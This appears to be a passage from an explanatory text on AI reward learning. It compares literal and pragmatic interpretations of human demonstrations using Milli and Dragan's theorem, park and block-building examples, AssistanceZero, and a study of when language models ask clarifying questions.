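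Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Twenty ignored or swiped past posts partly to inform the algorithm, and 19 made searches for the same reason. When adjusting his feed, one man spent more time on snowboarding videos than on badminton videos because snowboarding was a new interest that the app had yet to learn, while badminton was a known one. A platform can't easily tell a deliberate search from an ordinary one, and several people complained that a search they needed only once had filled their feeds with related posts.

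People can also misstate a preference in words, to a chatbot that remembers its users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. Only 84 of the memories, or 4 percent, followed a detectable request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64 percent, among 7,051 memory updates. Users therefore influence what ChatGPT remembers mostly through what they happen to say. Dash and colleagues also judged that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had told the chatbot, so ChatGPT would probably store a deliberate misstatement as fact.

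Some users choose their words with this in mind. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China and found that some disclosed information selectively or disguised what they typed. They did so mainly to protect their privacy, which makes this closer to hiding than to the listener's skip. Others opened a new chat to reset a chatbot that had got stuck on a bad instruction. Several participants believed that memory lasts only for a single conversation, so they might expect a new chat to erase things that the chatbot has kept. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people who built their own support chatbots wanted to decide what the chatbot remembered, and one suggested being able to block some memories temporarily. That control would let someone keep an old heartbreak out of today's conversation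 without pretending it never happened.

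## Reading a signal with the wrong model of the sender

A music service that assumes every skip means dislike will misjudge a listener who tactically skips a song she likes, but treating every skip as a tactic would misjudge everyone who simply dislikes the song. The same problem arises even when a person and a reward learner want the same thing, because the same action often fits both teaching and simply doing the task.

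### Too little and too much

In Milli and Dragan's version of the park example, a walker who is teaching always crosses the grass if she thinks it is fine. A pragmatic learner expects this, so when it sees her on the pavement it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. A literal learner that sees the same walk still gives a probability of 1/3 that crossing the grass is fine.

If the walker is teaching, the literal learner infers too little. She takes the pavement to show that the grass is forbidden, but the robot still sees one chance in three that it may use the grass. If the walker is literal and thinks the grass is fine, she takes the pavement half the time, and whenever she does, the pragmatic learner infers too much and wrongly concludes that the grass is forbidden.

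More evidence soon corrects the literal learner but may not correct the pragmatic learner. Suppose a literal walker takes the pavement on Monday and the grass on Tuesday. The literal learner now knows that the grass is fine. The pragmatic learner has seen something it thought impossible under either goal, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. If it allows for slips and expects them equally often under both goals, it only returns to even odds.

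### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where the person and the learner share a payoff, a literal learner that misreads a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic learner that misreads a literal person.

The proof starts from a literal person and defines the literal learner as the best reply to her. A pedagogic person is anyone who does at least as well with that learner as the literal person does. The pragmatic learner is the best reply to the pedagogic person. Three comparisons follow:

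1. With a pedagogic person, the pragmatic learner does at least as well as the literal learner, because it is the best reply to her.
2. With a literal learner, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal person, by definition.
3. With a literal person, the literal learner does at least as well as the pragmatic learner, because it is the best reply to her.

Together, these rank all four pairs. The table shows the ranking for the park by squared error and by reward. The squared error compares the robot's belief with the truth, counting "fine" as 1 and "forbidden" as 0. For the reward, the robot again has a parcel to carry, but cutting across now saves 5 units instead of 1 if the grass is fine and still does 2 units of damage if it is forbidden, so the robot should cut across whenever it gives "fine" a probability above 2/7.

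| Walker | Learner | Average squared error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A pragmatic learner gains nothing from watching a literal walker. A robot that kept its initial belief of 1/2 would have the same average squared error, 0.25, and would earn 1.5 by cutting across every time.

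The theorem allows the person to make any mistakes, as long as her teaching leaves the pair no worse off than if she had not tried to teach. The condition on the learner is much stricter, because it must respond optimally to its model of her. The payoff can be either the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the learner's inference.

A designer needs a slightly different comparison, because a designer chooses the learner but usually not the person. The question is how the two learners compare across the people who will use them, which depends on how many of those people teach. Reading the walker pragmatically lowers squared error by 0.06 if she is teaching and raises it by 0.08 if she is literal, so it lowers average error only if more than 60 percent of walkers teach. The same reading raises reward by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 0.25 in the second, so it raises average reward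 if more than 20 percent teach. The theorem does guarantee that the literal learner's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic learner's, which matters to a designer who has no idea what share of people teach.

None of this applies to people whose interests differ from the learner's. The gardener who adds a degree to her request gets the temperature she wants, but a controller that takes her literally ends up a degree above its own target, so the second comparison fails. If the controller instead discounts an honest request, it ends up a degree below its target, so in this example the two mistakes are equally bad for the controller.

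### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan ran both learners on the paths from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, in which some people just did the task and others tried to show which colors were safe. After each path, each learner guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. In line with the theorem, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people just doing the task than the literal learner did with people trying to show the safe colors.

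Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better with people who were showing, which could not happen if the pragmatic learner were the best response to them. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that reading them literally is better. But the pragmatic learner had no visible advantage in the one situation it was designed for.

When a program generated the paths by following the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal learner, as expected. So the real teachers must have departed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them were not really teaching. When they compared how well the two models fit each person, the literal model fit better for 89.7 percent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0 percent of the would-be teachers. They then simulated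 a group in which only 70 percent of people taught. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

They also mixed the two styles within a single path. At each step, the simulated person followed the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model otherwise. For the would-be teachers as a group, α = 0.5 fit best, and the pragmatic learner scored 97 percent on people simulated with that value. When each simulated person had a separate α, estimated from a real participant, the learner scored 90 percent. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fit people far better than either pure model, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some steps that people take, and mixing in a little of the other model raises it.

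These simulations explain only part of the gap, because a pragmatic learner with 90 percent accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner is also more robust to these departures.

The assumed level of noise may be part of the reason. Milli and Dragan took their settings from Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them so that simulated paths would look like people's. These settings give the literal observer a temperature of 3, which means it models choices as very noisy. At that temperature, a step that loses 2 points is still about half as likely as one that loses none. Such an observer draws cautious conclusions and is hard to mislead. A pragmatic learner that modeled choices as noisier might have performed better.

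People seem to be less brittle than the pragmatic model. Ho and colleagues' human observers did no worse when told that a partner was showing, even when the partner had only been doing the task.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

A more accurate model of people may not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner the mixed model, which predicts would-be teachers much better than the pure pedagogic one, but the learner's guesses about the reward did not improve. They then proved that a model that predicts behavior better can be worse at inferring goals.

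Their proof uses abstract symbols, but the numbers fit a park with three routes: across the grass, along the pavement, or by the road outside. Suppose nine walkers, whose opinions about the grass we know, chose as follows:

| | Grass | Pavement | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think grass is fine (3 walkers) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Think grass is forbidden (6 walkers) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Models A and B both predict that people who think the grass is fine cross it 2/3 of the time and take the pavement 1/3 of the time. For people who think it is forbidden, model A predicts the pavement 1/3 of the time and the road 2/3 of the time, exactly as in the data, while model B reverses these two figures. The nine choices have a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, under model A and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, under model B, so they are four times as likely under model A.

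Now suppose a learner has to work out each walker's opinion from the route, starting from even odds. Under both models, the grass and the road give the opinion away, so only the three pavement walkers are in doubt. Model A considers the pavement equally likely under either opinion, so it gives each of the three true answers a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1/8, or 0.125. Model B gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3 for anyone on the pavement. This is right for two of the three walkers, so the total is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model B therefore infers better. (The paper prints the second total with one factor of 2/3 too many. That would make it 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the result.)

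Model B scores higher here by luck. The learner starts from even odds although twice as many walkers think the grass is forbidden, and model B's error about the routes happens to offset this error in the prior. With the correct prior of 1/3 for "fine", model A would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and model B only 16/125, or 0.128. But even without such luck, a model can predict poorly and infer goals no worse for it. For example, a model that is badly wrong about how fast people walk will predict their movements poorly, but if it is equally wrong whatever they think of the grass, the error won't affect what it infers about their goals.

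Something similar happened in a much larger assistance game. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they have in mind. The researchers trained it with eight different models of the builder:

- Two models simply pursued reward, one of them in roughly the noisily rational way. They were the worst at predicting people's actions, and they produced the worst assistants.
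- Three models imitated recorded building sessions. The best of these predicted people's actions better than any other model, but it built too slowly. After ten minutes it had finished 41 percent of a house, compared with 80 percent for real people.
- Three models combined imitation with some planning. They predicted individual actions slightly less well than the imitators but built at close to human speed, and they produced the best assistants.

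The poor results for the reward-driven models count against noisily rational choice as a safe default, but they don't support pragmatic learners, since none of the eight models explicitly modeled teaching. In a study, 16 participants rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. The participants were impressed by how the final assistant handled corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed others like them, as if the person had meant the correction to apply to the whole wall.

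Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a mixed answer on whether it still makes sense to work on better models of people. They prove that, when actions can vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behavior and still lead the learner to a very wrong reward. But the proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to see.

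Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. A model with half the divergence has half the maximum error, though its actual error can still be higher. Hong and colleagues analyze two biases in detail, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works, so it remains unclear how well the condition describes people who are teaching.

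Literal reading does not prevent every kind of mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage to inference than the irrational behavior itself. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she can't see the better one further off, and the learner concludes that the nearby one must be almost as good. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the learner mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and moves toward the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer who can't avoid being wrong may at least be able to choose a less harmful mistake. Milli and Dragan make the same kind of argument for literal learners.

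### Does pragmatic reading give people more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do than a literal robot does, even if its model of them is wrong, and so leaves them more control over the result. In their block task, the person's block determines what a pragmatic robot builds, but it doesn't change what a literal robot builds if that robot starts out fairly confident that the goal is the L.

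To work out what this control is worth on average, suppose the robot starts by giving the other shape a probability of 1/4, which is also how often people want it. The pair scores 2 for the right shape and 0 for the wrong one. The literal robot always builds the L, so it averages 1.5 with both teachers and literal people. A pragmatic robot that treats a side block as a sure sign of the other shape scores 2 every time with teachers. With literal people it averages only 1.25, because half of those who want the L put their block at the side and get the wrong shape.

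On these figures, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. If people wanted the other shape only a tenth of the time, that threshold would rise to 78 percent, because the robot would rarely need correcting and would often correct itself when it was already right.

So the reply does not fully answer the objection. Milli and Dragan's theorem concerns how well a pair does when the robot has misjudged the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider what a person could achieve if she knew how the robot would respond. A literal person doesn't know this, so she can make the robot build the wrong shape without realizing it.

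The reply is stronger when people use the same robot repeatedly. Someone who wanted the L and got the other shape can put her block on top next time, but no move will get the other shape from the literal robot. The literal robot has the same flaw in the parcel game with the larger time saving. It cuts across after seeing the walker on either route, so a walker who knows that the grass is forbidden can't keep the robot off it. If a robot could do serious or irreversible damage, it might be worth accepting a lower average score to have a way to stop it.

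### Estimating a person's style

A learner that knew which people were teaching could read each person correctly, but behavior gives only faint clues about who is teaching, as the simulated observer in *Communication in Action* showed. A longer record of each person's behavior may help. *AssistanceZero* reports that its imitation models predicted people better when they could use earlier actions, and suggests that such models can adapt to differences in skill. They might also adapt to differences in teaching style, though the paper didn't test this.

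The learner may not need a precise estimate. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) studies a related case in which a person can either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. If she chooses between these deliberately, the choice itself is informative. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have corrected it probably thinks all the available corrections are bad, for example because every corrected path goes through lava.

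In Milli's simulations, a learner that assumed the person chose deliberately went badly wrong when the person chose at random. When the choice was at least moderately deliberate, it mattered little whether the learner estimated exactly how deliberate. Milli therefore advises dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly and using it for everyone else. A wrong estimate could even lose less reward than the correct one, which is another case of a more accurate model giving a worse result.

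### Hedging between the readings

If the learner can't tell which kind of person it is watching, it can average over both. Suppose the robot in the park thinks the walker is as likely to be teaching as not. Among walkers who think the grass is fine, a teacher never takes the pavement and a literal walker takes it half the time, so the robot expects to see such a walker on the pavement 1/4 of the time. After seeing someone there, it gives "fine" a probability of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

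The hedging robot gets most of the benefit of reading teachers correctly, with very little loss of accuracy when the walkers are literal. Its average squared error is 0.02 with teachers and 0.18 with literal walkers, compared with 0.06 and 0.17 for a literal learner. The robot also never becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, so it can revise its estimate if it sees someone cross.

But hedging between readings helps only if one of them is about right. Milli and Dragan hedged by giving their learner a mixed model, and it did no better with real teachers than the pure pedagogic model. If neither reading describes what people do, averaging the two won't capture how they behave.

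### Asking

The robot could also ask the walker, but it should ask whether it may walk on the grass rather than which route she prefers. Someone who thinks the grass is fine and has no preference may still answer "the pavement", and the robot still wouldn't know whether the grass is allowed.

Questions take up people's time, so a good assistant would ask more often when it has reason to doubt its interpretation of a particular person. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. The models followed instructions for building structures with colored blocks, and some instructions left out a color or a number. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the previous structure. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only when this guess was correct. The other, Literal Lisa, left out details just as often, but the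 guess was wrong in 8 of 12 cases.

In one version of the test, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 lower and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.1 lower. People's ratings differed more between the two speakers. On complete instructions, all three models were equally confident with both speakers, as they should have been.

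In the other version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking was therefore better than guessing whenever the guess had less than a 75 percent chance of being right. A builder who understood the speakers would always question Lisa and never Pia, earning 180 points on the 24 incomplete instructions if every structure came out as intended. Always asking would earn 120 points, and never asking would earn 80.

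| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1, whose ratings had most strongly reflected the difference between the speakers, almost never asked questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. None of the models used its doubts about Lisa to decide sensibly when to ask. The human participants who asked any questions did so on 37.1 percent of trials with Lisa and 27.5 percent with Pia, even though nobody answered them. When the researchers asked the models to compare the speakers, the models' answers reflected that Lisa was harder to work with but wrongly attributed this to her leaving out more information.

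These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that many language models in the literature it reviews fall back on literal readings when meaning depends on context. But with Pia, the three models in Bila and colleagues' test made the natural guess between 89 and 98 percent of the time without any prompting. They could infer more than the literal meaning but were poor at judging when not to.

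### Making learners easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest building simple learners that people find easy to teach, rather than learners that make delicate assumptions about how people teach. The second comparison in their proof supports this, because a person who gets better at teaching a literal learner can only improve the result. Simple learners are also easier to predict. But simplicity won't help where a literal learner has already settled on an answer, as in the block task.

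A designer can also give people hints about how a learner will interpret their behavior. Some indirect evidence suggests that people would pick up on such hints. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had 60 people lay out rooms in a simple computer game, placing identical-looking keys on trays to help a player work out which key opened which door. A tray close to both doors might be the most convenient, but a key on a tray near only one door shows more clearly which door it opens. A model based on the trade-off between clarity and convenience matched the participants' choices closely (a correlation of 0.95), while a model based only on convenience did not (0.32).

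Another 50 people then judged which door each key would open. They often considered where else the designer could have put the key. If a key lay midway between two doors, they reasoned that a helpful designer would have put the key to the left-hand door further left, so this one probably opened the right-hand door. A model of this reasoning matched their judgments slightly better than one based on distance alone (0.95 against 0.91).

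The players in that game were interpreting a room rather than teaching a machine, so applying the result to reward learners is a guess. But a designer can do much more than arrange keys on trays. For example, the robot in the park could tell its owner at the start that it will stay off any grass she avoids, and that she should walk across a lawn once if she wants it to cross lawns too.
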